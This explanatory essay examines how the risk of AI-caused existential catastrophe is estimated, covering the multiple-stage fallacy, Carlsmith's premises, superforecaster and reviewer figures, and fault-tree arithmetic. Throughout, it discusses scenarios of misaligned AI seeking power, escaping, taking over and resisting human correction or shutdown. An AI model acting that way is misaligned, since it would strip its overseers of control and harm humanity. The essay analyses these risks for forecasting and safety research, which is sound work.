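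Sometimes an earlier stage makes a later one less likely. Silver thought that if Trump got far enough, the Republican Party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop him. He was wrong about the party, but he was right to consider how it would react to Trump's earlier success. The same applies to Carlsmith's premises. A trillion dollars of damage from AI would be evidence that people are bad at controlling it, but would also frighten governments into trying harder. Anyone who corrects for the multiple-stage fallacy by raising all the later probabilities is assuming that the earlier stages make the later ones more likely overall.

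### Pessimists make the same mistake

Splitting a risk into stages can also make it look too large, if the stages are the ones humanity must get through to survive. Suppose a pessimist argues that 24 things will change when AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and that each change might defeat a safety method that worked before. Humanity has to deal with all 24 at the first attempt. If we give it a 95% chance of handling each change and multiply, its chance of survival comes out at 29%.

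This argument has the same weakness as the sceptic's, because one good solution might deal with many of the changes at once. Someone could similarly have argued that AI would never make attractive pictures, because it would have to learn how to draw hands and birds, which colours go together, and so on. Image generators learned these things from the same training, so the chance of success was much higher than the product of two dozen separate chances.

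The pessimist can reply that developers had many attempts at image generation. The early pictures were terrible, but they did no serious harm, and developers kept improving the method. Developers might not get a second attempt with an AI able to overpower humanity. That is a good reason to lower the probability of success at each stage, perhaps by a lot, but not to treat the stages as independent.

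### What superforecasters did with Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises given the ones before it. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) compares their median answers from May 2023 with his own from 2021.

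| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
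| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1%** |

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median for the whole argument. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain this gap, but it can also appear without anyone making a mistake, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives them 5% and 60%, another 60% and 5%, and the last 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But multiplying each person's own two numbers gives 3%, 3% and 1%, and the median of those is 3%.

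Multiplying the stages can also produce a higher estimate than judging the whole argument directly. When 21 superforecasters first answered these questions, working alone in September 2022, their median estimates for the premises multiplied to about 0.9%, but their median for the whole argument was 0.3%. We therefore can't measure the fallacy by comparing the two group figures.

In its survey, Good Judgment asked the forecasters whether multiplying gave them a significantly different answer from the one they would have given to the whole question, and if so, in which direction. About a dozen of the 21 gave a total that matched the product of their probabilities for the premises, which suggests that they simply multiplied. Two gave much higher totals. One gave 15% when the product was about 0.4%, and the other gave 5% when it was about 0.007%. These two may have corrected for the fallacy,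 or they may have included catastrophes that don't need all six premises. At least one other forecaster gave a lower total, 12% when the product was 16%.

The superforecasters also answered a question that didn't use Carlsmith's stages. They gave a 6% chance that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. That is six times the 1% they gave for Carlsmith's argument, but the 6% is conditional on AGI existing by 2070, covers 130 more years, and includes loss-of-control catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's route.

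Adjusting for the assumption about AGI would bring 6% down to 2.4%, because the superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. The extra 130 years could account for the rest of the gap with 1%, or for none of it if most of the danger comes soon after AGI arrives. The superforecasters also gave APS systems an 80% chance of being possible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI, so they didn't think the two terms meant the same thing.

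Results from a separate contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, suggest that the six stages aren't the main reason for superforecasters' low numbers. In that tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, without being taken through a list of premises. Their median was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI specialists. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, so we can't compare this directly with the 1% either. The superforecasters may also be wrong, since both they and the specialists had underestimated AI progress on the tournament questions that had come due by the middle of 2025.

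### Are people better at judging the whole?

Carlsmith argues that even if breaking a risk into stages biases the estimate, that doesn't show it's better to estimate the probability of the catastrophe directly, since short arguments can hide steps.

Experiments support him. In a 1973 study by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, people chose between two bets. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 48%, slightly worse than the first bet's 50%. They seem to have started from the 90% and not reduced it enough.

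People who judge a chain of likely steps as a whole tend to overrate it, which is the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy. If a forecaster's direct estimate is higher than the product of their stage probabilities, the direct estimate could be wrong. But Bar-Hillel's experiment used independent draws with known odds. The stages of an AI risk depend on one another and nobody knows their odds, so the experiment doesn't show which error is larger for AI.

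In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found that decomposition improved estimates of quantities that were very large and that people were very unsure of, but often worsened estimates of more ordinary quantities. People are certainly unsure about AI catastrophe. But when people multiply guesses about quantities, the errors partly cancel because some guesses are too high and others too low. If a forecaster avoids high probabilities at every stage, the errors all lower the final estimate.

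There is less evidence about staged probabilities for real events. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament from which the company grew, who recalled that its top forecasters used stages all the time. This is only an anecdote, but the tournament checked forecasts against what happened. Most of its questions resolved within about a year, though, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes in a way that nobody can with a forecast for 2070.

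### A ten-stage forecast, three years later

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used stages to estimate the probability that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. They made each stage's probability conditional on the earlier stages.

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
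| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a long delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
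| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The estimates for the software stages have held up worst. Leading AI agents have reached the limit of what METR's software tasks can reliably measure, and their successful runs have mostly cost far less than paying an expert to do the same task. People now seem much more likely to find the algorithms, and the 16% estimate for cost looks far too low. It is less clear whether AI can learn every job faster than people do. An agent can practise programming quickly because a computer can check its answers, but much human work gives slower and vaguer feedback.

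There has been less progress on the physical stages. Companies are spending huge sums on chips and data centres, but not yet enough to replace most human labour, and nobody sells a cheap robot that can do most manual jobs. No law, war, pandemic or depression has halted AI development, though one still could in the 17 years that remain.

If we treat the first three stages as certain and leave the other seven unchanged, the total rises from 0.4% to about 10%. If we also raise the stages about robots and chips to 80% each, the total rises to 24%. It goes no higher because the combined probability of the last five stages, that nothing derails progress, is only 38%.

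That 38% chance of avoiding derailment should also rise as the software improves. Suppose the risk of derailment is spread evenly over the 20 years from 2023 to 2043. If the AI arrived in 2030 instead of 2043, a war or pandemic would have only seven years to stop it, and the chance of avoiding derailment would be 71%. Evidence about the first stage therefore changes the last five, and someone who updates only the first will get an answer that is too low.

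The 0.4% estimate now looks much too low, though AI that meets the definition could still fail to arrive by 2043. It looks too low more because particular stages were poorly estimated than because there were many stages. The 16% for cost alone cut the total by a factor of six. Listing the stages was still useful because it lets us see which estimates went wrong, which we couldn't have done with a bare forecast of "under 1%".

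### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The argument over stages resumed in 2026, after the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five ways in which humanity might escape a catastrophe from misaligned AI, each on the supposition that the ones before it had failed:

1. Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70%).
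3. Researchers find better methods that work (70%).
4. The AI does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60%).
5. The AI can't defeat humanity even if it tries (20%).

A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80, or 2.6%. Even so, he thinks the average person is much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash, and he calls the situation very dire.

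He also expected someone to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy. He replied that he had conditioned on the earlier failures, and that his stages aren't like the ones Silver used for Trump. Once Trump had survived the first three stages, he was likely to survive the rest. But even if people build misaligned AI agents and there are no warning signs, it doesn't follow that everyone will die.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying you have conditioned on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it well. He objected especially to taking an "outside view" of each step, judging it by a general sense of how such things tend to go. He imagined someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence year by year, who decides that 99% feels reasonable for each year. Over a century this gives a 63% chance that superintelligence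 kills everyone, though the person may know nothing about the year 2093. Multiplying the stages raises the estimated risk in this example instead of lowering it, because each stage is a year of survival.

He also thinks the list leaves out too many routes. People could use an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity, one rogue system could do enormous harm even if most were aligned, and humans could lose power gradually. But the 2.6% covers only misalignment, and Bentham's Bulldog gives misuse a separate 8%, which answers part of the objection. Anyone who quotes 2.6% as his estimate of total AI risk, though, makes the mistake Harms describes.

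Harms has a different complaint about the first stage, which is that its 10% includes the chance of a worldwide ban. He thinks the chance that we stop shouldn't make people worry less, because we would have to choose to stop.

The estimates for better methods and for shutting the AI down are the easiest to criticize as poorly conditioned. If ordinary training fails, alignment is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and better methods are less likely to work too. If we lower their chance of success from 70% to 40%, the risk doubles to 5.2%. If we also halve the chance that people shut the AI down, from 60% to 30%, the risk reaches 9.1%. But a visible failure of ordinary training would probably draw far more money and talent into finding better methods and make governments more willing to intervene. If that effect is strong enough, the original estimates of 70% and 60% could be too low.

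## Does listing many routes to disaster make it look too large?

Harms complained, among other things, that Bentham's Bulldog had left out too many routes to disaster. Adding a route can never lower the probability that at least one of them happens, so a pessimist can make a risk look large by listing more routes. A sceptic can similarly make it look small by listing more stages that must all happen, because adding a stage can never raise the probability of the whole sequence.

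Kaj Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that AI could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. In his summary, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he complains that most discussion had followed a single story, in which a research group builds AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Anyone who finds one part of that story implausible may then dismiss the whole risk.

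Sotala offers alternatives for each part. An AI might become dangerously capable by improving its own intelligence, by running much faster, or by using existing surplus computing power. It could also cause a catastrophe with less power than it would need to dominate the world. The alternatives can also combine. In an earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he points out that an AI that had gradually gained power through the economy might later find a way to become far more powerful.

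His argument is still partly a chain, because the AI has to become capable, gain autonomy and turn against people. Suppose each of these three stages can happen in only one way, which has a 30% chance. The chance of disaster is then 0.3³, or 2.7%. If each stage can instead happen in three independent ways, each with a 30% chance, the chance of completing a stage is 66% and the chance of disaster is 28%.

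However, having more ways to complete one stage doesn't make the other stages more likely. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Even if this made superhuman ability certain, the AI would still need a reason to harm people.

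### What four routes add up to

The chance that at least one route leads to disaster is one minus the chance that none does. For four independent routes with a 10% chance each, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

But the routes may all depend on the same condition, such as AI becoming extremely capable. Suppose this condition has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each of the four routes has an independent 20% chance of happening, and otherwise none can happen. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 30%. If the four routes always happen together, that chance is only 10%.

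In every row of this table, each of the four routes has a 10% chance.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance of each route if it does | Chance that at least one route happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

The difference grows as the list gets longer. Twenty independent routes at 10% each give an 88% chance of disaster. If they all need the condition that has a 50% chance, the total is 49%. Adding more routes that need it cannot raise the total above 50%.

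Routes can also exclude one another, which raises the total slightly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is obedient. If it is, a coup has a 20% chance, and if it isn't, an AI takeover has a 20% chance. Each disaster then has a 10% chance overall. Because they can't both happen, the chance that one of them happens is 20%, compared with 19% if they were independent.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

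Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they draw fault trees, especially at AND gates, where several backups must all fail. If a reactor has two emergency pumps that each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.01% of the time.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 showed why this can be far too optimistic. A worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that should have backed one another up. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out almost all the emergency generators.

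When engineers can identify a common cause, they add it to the tree as an event of its own, so that one flood disables both pumps. When they can't, they often estimate β, the fraction of each pump's failures that also affect the other. If q is the chance that one pump fails, then:

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent pumps.

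If the probability of each disaster and each safeguard failure stays the same, a common cause makes it less likely that at least one disaster happens, but more likely that all the safeguards fail. Suppose one careless AI company is the most likely source of several different disasters and also runs several of the safeguards against them. Someone who treats these events as independent will overestimate the chance that some disaster starts and underestimate the chance that every safeguard then fails.

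### When survival needs everything to go right

Nate Soares takes the disjunctive view further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins the future within our lifetimes above 90%, because so many things have to go right to prevent it. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep the technology from leaking. Governments have to avoid blunders that would stop anyone from using AI to make the world safe.

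If survival requires every item on the list to go right, the failure of any one leads to ruin, so "survival is conjunctive" and "ruin is disjunctive" are the same claim. Soares recognizes that the items are correlated, mainly because a world that is incompetent at one will probably be incompetent at the rest. He says listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

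For example, suppose humanity must succeed at ten tasks to survive. There is a 10% chance that it is very competent and would succeed at each task with a probability of 98%. Otherwise, it would succeed at each with a probability of 60%. Its average chance on any one task is about 64%, and multiplying ten of those gives a 1.1% chance of survival. The correct figure, which accounts for the correlation between tasks, is 0.1 × 0.98¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.6¹⁰, or 8.7%. That is about eight times as high, but the chance of ruin is still above 90%. Nearly all of the 8.7% comes from the case where humanity is very competent, so someone who disagrees with Soares should argue about how likely that case is rather than about the ten tasks one by one.

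The list has other weaknesses. Soares admits that some items can compensate for others, since a good enough technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. In that case, failing at one item doesn't guarantee ruin. At least one item has come true, because leading AI companies now employ alignment researchers who work on the models under development. One reader objected that the list doesn't state a crucial premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

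A forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report also suggested asking how humanity could reach a state in which an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, just as good board game players look for positions from which they can expect to win. He worried that Carlsmith's premises make readers picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over, when safety requires that nobody ever deploys a system that would. His probabilities for the six premises multiplied to 30%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

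Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future covers too much, including misuse of aligned AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether we reach a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity.

The point about the number of developers is the stronger part of the proposal. A takeover by one project's AI may require several things to go wrong, but any one of the projects could produce a takeover. One person in an online discussion gave the first AGI a 35% chance of having a motive to take over, a 25% chance of being misaligned if so, a 75% chance of then getting access to resources, and an 80% chance of then being strong enough to win. These multiply to about 5%. Twenty independent projects with the same risk would give a 66% chance of at least one takeover. But the projects aren't independent, and later developers can learn from earlier ones,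 so this person put the total at only about 25%.

### Four safeguards that all have to fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival, but they look for alternative ways to survive rather than a list of requirements. They treat their four survival stories (scientific barriers, a ban on research, alignment, and oversight) as layers in a "Swiss cheese" model of accidents. Each layer has holes, and an accident happens only if the holes in all the layers line up.

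If each of the four safeguards has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%, and at 10% each, it is 0.01%.

A moderate disagreement about each safeguard becomes an enormous one about the overall chance of destruction. Suppose a pessimist gives each safeguard a 90% chance of failing and an optimist gives each 10%. The pessimist thinks each failure is nine times as likely as the optimist does, but thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly give 6,561 as the ratio between the two estimates of survival. That ratio is only about three, in the optimist's favor.

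Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be more than 75% sure that its goals or human oversight would save us, to keep the risk below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but some people will easily accept 75%. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply about 97% for the comparable steps. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a period of thousands of years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figures ought to be higher than estimates of extinction by 2070.

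We can learn little from the 6% figure, because it depends on counting four safeguards. The first two are both ways for AI to stay too weak to destroy us. If we merged them and still gave each remaining safeguard a 50% chance of failing, the risk would double to 12.5%. If we instead split one of the four into two, the risk would halve to about 3%.

Cappelen and colleagues say their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive instead of just criticizing stories about doom. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as reversing the usual starting assumption that humanity will survive. Asking for an explanation is a good way to expose vague optimism, but failing to give one isn't strong evidence that we won't survive. In 1950, few people could have explained how the world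 would get through the next 75 years without a nuclear war.

### Do the safeguards depend on one another?

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the safeguards overlap. If AI becomes very powerful, the best way to oversee it may be to use other AI systems, which will work only if those systems are aligned. So if alignment fails, some forms of oversight fail too. Grossi assumes that oversight that would have worked is equally likely to rely on aligned AI or not, so once alignment has failed, the chance that oversight saves us falls from 50% to 25%. The risk of destruction then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. When he adds an overlap between oversight and a ban on research, the risk rises to 10.4%.

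These numbers don't refute the original calculation. The 50% for oversight was already conditional on alignment having failed, so a proper estimate would have excluded any oversight that needs aligned AI. Grossi's example is a useful warning that people may choose 50% without really imagining the earlier failures.

He has a better objection, which is that a failed attempt to strengthen one safeguard can weaken another. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to try to ban powerful AI, and research loses its funding. If someone builds it anyway, the methods for controlling it may be out of date. Conditional probabilities can represent this effect, but a list of four separate safeguards makes it easy to miss.

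Leonard Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that humanity might survive in ways the list omits. For example, if there are many superhuman AI systems, the aligned ones might restrain the rest. He says the survival method therefore gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas traditional lists like Carlsmith's give a lower bound. He recommends combining the two.

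In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their estimate is an upper bound, and they are happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story. But they doubt they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for missing it, such as illness, a better party or a problem with the babysitter. You could have overlooked a reason, but it would be odd if your friend missed the party for one you hadn't listed.

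The analogy works because we have all seen many people miss parties. Nobody has watched a civilisation survive superhuman AI, so we have much less reason to think the list is nearly complete. Grossi points out that we also can't easily estimate how much it omits. Adding one unknown survival story with a 50% chance of success cuts the 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.4%.

Dung's bounds also hold only if the probabilities inside each method are right. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% and the four-safeguard estimate of 6.25% therefore don't show that the risk lies between those two figures. Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is already above that range.

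### Do people notice what a list leaves out?

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this in 1978 using fault trees for a car that won't start. Some people saw a tree with several branches missing and judged how often the cause would be something not shown. They gave about 22% to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine. When the tree listed more of those causes separately, such as the starting system and the ignition, the probabilities people gave them added up to about 44%. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing branches, though they must have known about them. People also judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two.

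In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, according to how much supporting evidence each description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for its alternative, then the judged probability of A is:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone gives the phrase "an AI catastrophe" a support of 20 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 80. They then judge the probability of a catastrophe to be 20%. Suppose the first phrase is replaced with a list of three kinds of catastrophe that together cover exactly the same cases. If each kind has a support of 12, their total is 36, and the judged probability rises to 36/116, or about 31%.

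Tversky and Koehler found this pattern when they asked students how Americans die. On average, the students attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes. But their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, which was closer to the true share of more than 90%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when the students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately, even though the true share was below 10%. So listing the parts can improve an estimate that was too low or worsen one that was already too high.

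However, Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that listing unusual examples of a category can make people judge the category less probable. Describing several far-fetched AI disasters might therefore make the whole risk seem less likely than giving no examples would.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* defends a partly disjunctive model by arguing that covering more kinds of catastrophe should make us more confident in the final estimate. The fault-tree experiment supports this, because people neglect possibilities they aren't shown. But people may also give a new category some probability just because it is on the list, even if an earlier category already covers it.

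### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Adding up many routes to a catastrophe can make the risk look too large if the probability of each route is overestimated. Some people call this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, because multiplying underestimated stages makes a risk look too small. Suppose there are 20 independent routes, each with a correct probability of 1%. The chance of at least one is 18%. Someone who uses 3% for every route because it seems suitably small will get 46%.

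People rarely write such a calculation down. More often they say only that the case for doom is disjunctive, which gives the impression that many small risks must add up to a big one. This is harder to check than a bad calculation, because nobody has stated the probabilities or how the routes overlap.

A better way to use a list is to ask how much each route adds if the earlier ones haven't happened. In the example with four routes and a shared condition, the first adds 10 percentage points, the second 8, the third 6.4 and the fourth 5.1. The later routes add less because part of their probability overlaps with that of the earlier ones, and because the condition is less likely to hold if the earlier ones haven't happened. The correction for the multiple-stage fallacy works in the opposite direction, since each stage that happens makes the next one more likely.

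### Models that use both forms

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner combine a chain with two alternatives in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they first published in 2025. Growiec and Prettner (2026) use four probabilities, each conditional on the outcomes before it:

- p₁: transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people can.
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions.
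- p₃: its goals are misaligned with human flourishing.
- p₄: if its goals start out aligned, people can't correct them later.

Their formula is:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term is the route through AI that is misaligned from the start. The second is the route through AI that starts out aligned but resists correction when circumstances change. Adding them doesn't count any overlap twice, because the factor (1 − p₃) limits the second route to cases where the first hasn't happened. If all four probabilities are 50%, the routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

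Very different beliefs can produce the same total. Growiec and Prettner also get about 20% by treating transformative AI as certain but giving takeover only a 30% chance, misalignment 30%, and later failure of correction 50%. They stress that these numbers are their own illustrations, not expert estimates. People with this second set of beliefs can't hope that the technology won't arrive, an outcome that people with the first set think is 50% likely.

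The formula also tacitly assumes that any aligned AI that people can't correct leads to doom, but such an AI would do harm only if its goals eventually needed correcting. Growiec and Prettner expect this to happen as side effects build up and people learn more about what they value. If the chance of it were only 50%, the second route's probability would halve and the total would fall from 19% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would raise the total.

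Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the outcomes according to whether AI first causes a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. They define an existential outcome as extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. If C is the catastrophe, E is an existential outcome, and Q is the chance of avoiding every such outcome after a catastrophe, then:

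P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The last term covers routes such as gradual disempowerment, which can happen without a sudden disaster. In the earlier example, a biological attack contributed an existential risk of 0.1% and gradual disempowerment contributed 1%, so anyone who considered only sudden catastrophes would miss most of the risk.

The two branches can't overlap, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The formula is therefore exact even if the same weak institutions make both branches more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of the probabilities in the formula, and they warn that evidence for one step on a route isn't evidence for the whole route.

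They also note that a useful policy can make Q look worse. Suppose catastrophes have a 10% chance and humanity would avoid a permanent loss after 90% of them, so this branch contributes 1%. A new safeguard then prevents mostly the milder ones, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 2% but also lowers the share after which humanity would avoid a permanent loss to 60%. The branch now contributes 0.8%, so the risk has fallen even though the average catastrophe is harder to recover from.

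### When the form is itself in dispute

Two people who agree about every probability will get the same chance of disaster, even if one lists the ways to survive and the other lists the steps to disaster. Suppose disaster requires three safeguards to fail, with conditional probabilities of 40%, 50% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of disaster. Counting the ways to survive, there is a 60% chance that the first safeguard works, a 20% chance that the first fails and the second works, and a 10% chance that only the third works. These add up to 90%, which leaves the same 10%. If someone's two answers differ, they have either left something out of one of the lists or judged the same event inconsistently.

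Sometimes people disagree about whether a disaster needs two failures or only one. Jackson and colleagues observe that people dispute the structure of catastrophe scenarios as well as the numbers in them. Suppose misaligned AI has a 40% chance, careless deployment has a 30% chance, and the two are independent. The chance of catastrophe is 12% if it needs both failures and 58% if either is enough. Someone who thinks the two accounts equally likely should put the chance of catastrophe at 35%, and could learn more by studying how AI failures spread than by refining the 40% or the 30%.

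## Which premises carry the disagreement?

People who accept the same argument structure can still disagree about its premises, usually about some far more than others. We can learn more by weighing the premises than by counting them, because in a count, a premise that everybody accepts matters as much as one that makes the conclusion a thousand times less likely.

### What a premise costs

We can weight each premise by how surprising it would be if true, measured in bits as −log₂ of its probability given the premises before it. Each bit halves the probability of the conclusion.

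On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, two of his six premises account for over 60% of the 4.3-bit total. One is that alignment will be much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive. The other is that power-seeking AI will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity. He gave each a 40% chance, so each adds 1.3 bits. The premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe adds less than 0.1. Proving that premise would raise his overall estimate only from 5.1% to 5.4%, whereas proving either 40% premise would raise it to 13%.

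The number of bits a premise adds depends on its place in the list, although the total doesn't. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, and they always hold or fail together. Whichever is listed first adds one bit, and the other adds none because it is certain once the first holds. A premise near the end of a list can therefore add few bits only because an earlier one already covers the same doubt.

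### Twelve reviewers of one argument

How much a premise lowers the overall probability also depends on who assigns the probabilities. Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own estimates, mostly for his six premises. A dash means the reviewer gave no separate number.

| Reviewer | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Alignment is harder | Damage over $1 trillion | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
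|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
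| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Thorstad's probability of 0.1% for the premise about alignment alone reduces the overall estimate by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits, which is more than twice the total reduction in bits from Carlsmith's whole argument.

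A less extreme pair shows how to divide up a disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave probabilities that multiply to about 44%. Those of Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, multiply to 0.4%. Dividing Kokotajlo's probability for each premise by Garfinkel's, in the order of the table, gives:

2.6 × 1.1 × 5 × 1.8 × 3.2 × 1.3 ≈ 107

Alignment contributes the factor of 5. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power, and he was sceptical of instrumental convergence as Carlsmith had stated it. Disempowerment contributes a factor of 3.2, because Kokotajlo doubted that humanity would get useful warning shots or respond well to them. Measured in bits, these two premises make up 59% of the gap. The date by which APS systems become possible makes up another 20%, and incentives make up less than 3%.

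AI has advanced so much since these reviews that both men might now accept the first two premises. If they did, and kept their other estimates the same, Kokotajlo's overall estimate would be 63% and Garfinkel's 1.7%, still a 37-fold difference.

However, Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, not 44%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought people should defer at least a little to pessimists. Neither point is about a single premise, so the six ratios don't capture all of his disagreement with Garfinkel.

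### Contested premises and costly ones

We measure how contested a premise is by the spread of probabilities that informed people give it. Nine of the reviewers gave a probability for every premise. For each premise, the next table leaves out the two highest and two lowest of the nine so that one or two extreme answers don't dominate. The last column divides the highest remaining probability by the lowest.

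| Premise | Cost to Carlsmith, in bits | Middle five reviewers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible by 2070 | 0.6 | 55–75% | 1.4 |
| Incentives | 0.3 | 50–80% | 1.6 |
| Alignment is harder | 1.3 | 40–75% | 1.9 |
| Damage over $1 trillion | 0.6 | 40–80% | 2.0 |
| Disempowerment | 1.3 | 30–80% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1 | 75–98% | 1.3 |

The damage premise lowers Carlsmith's overall probability estimate only half as much as the alignment premise does, but the reviewers disagree slightly more about the damage premise.

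The ratio of two people's estimates for a premise is the right measure of disagreement in a chain, because their totals differ by that factor if they agree on the other premises. It is less suitable for people who think catastrophe is likely and want to know the chance of escape. Estimates of 75% and 98% differ by a factor of only 1.3, but the corresponding chances that the premise fails, 25% and 2%, differ by a factor of 12.5.

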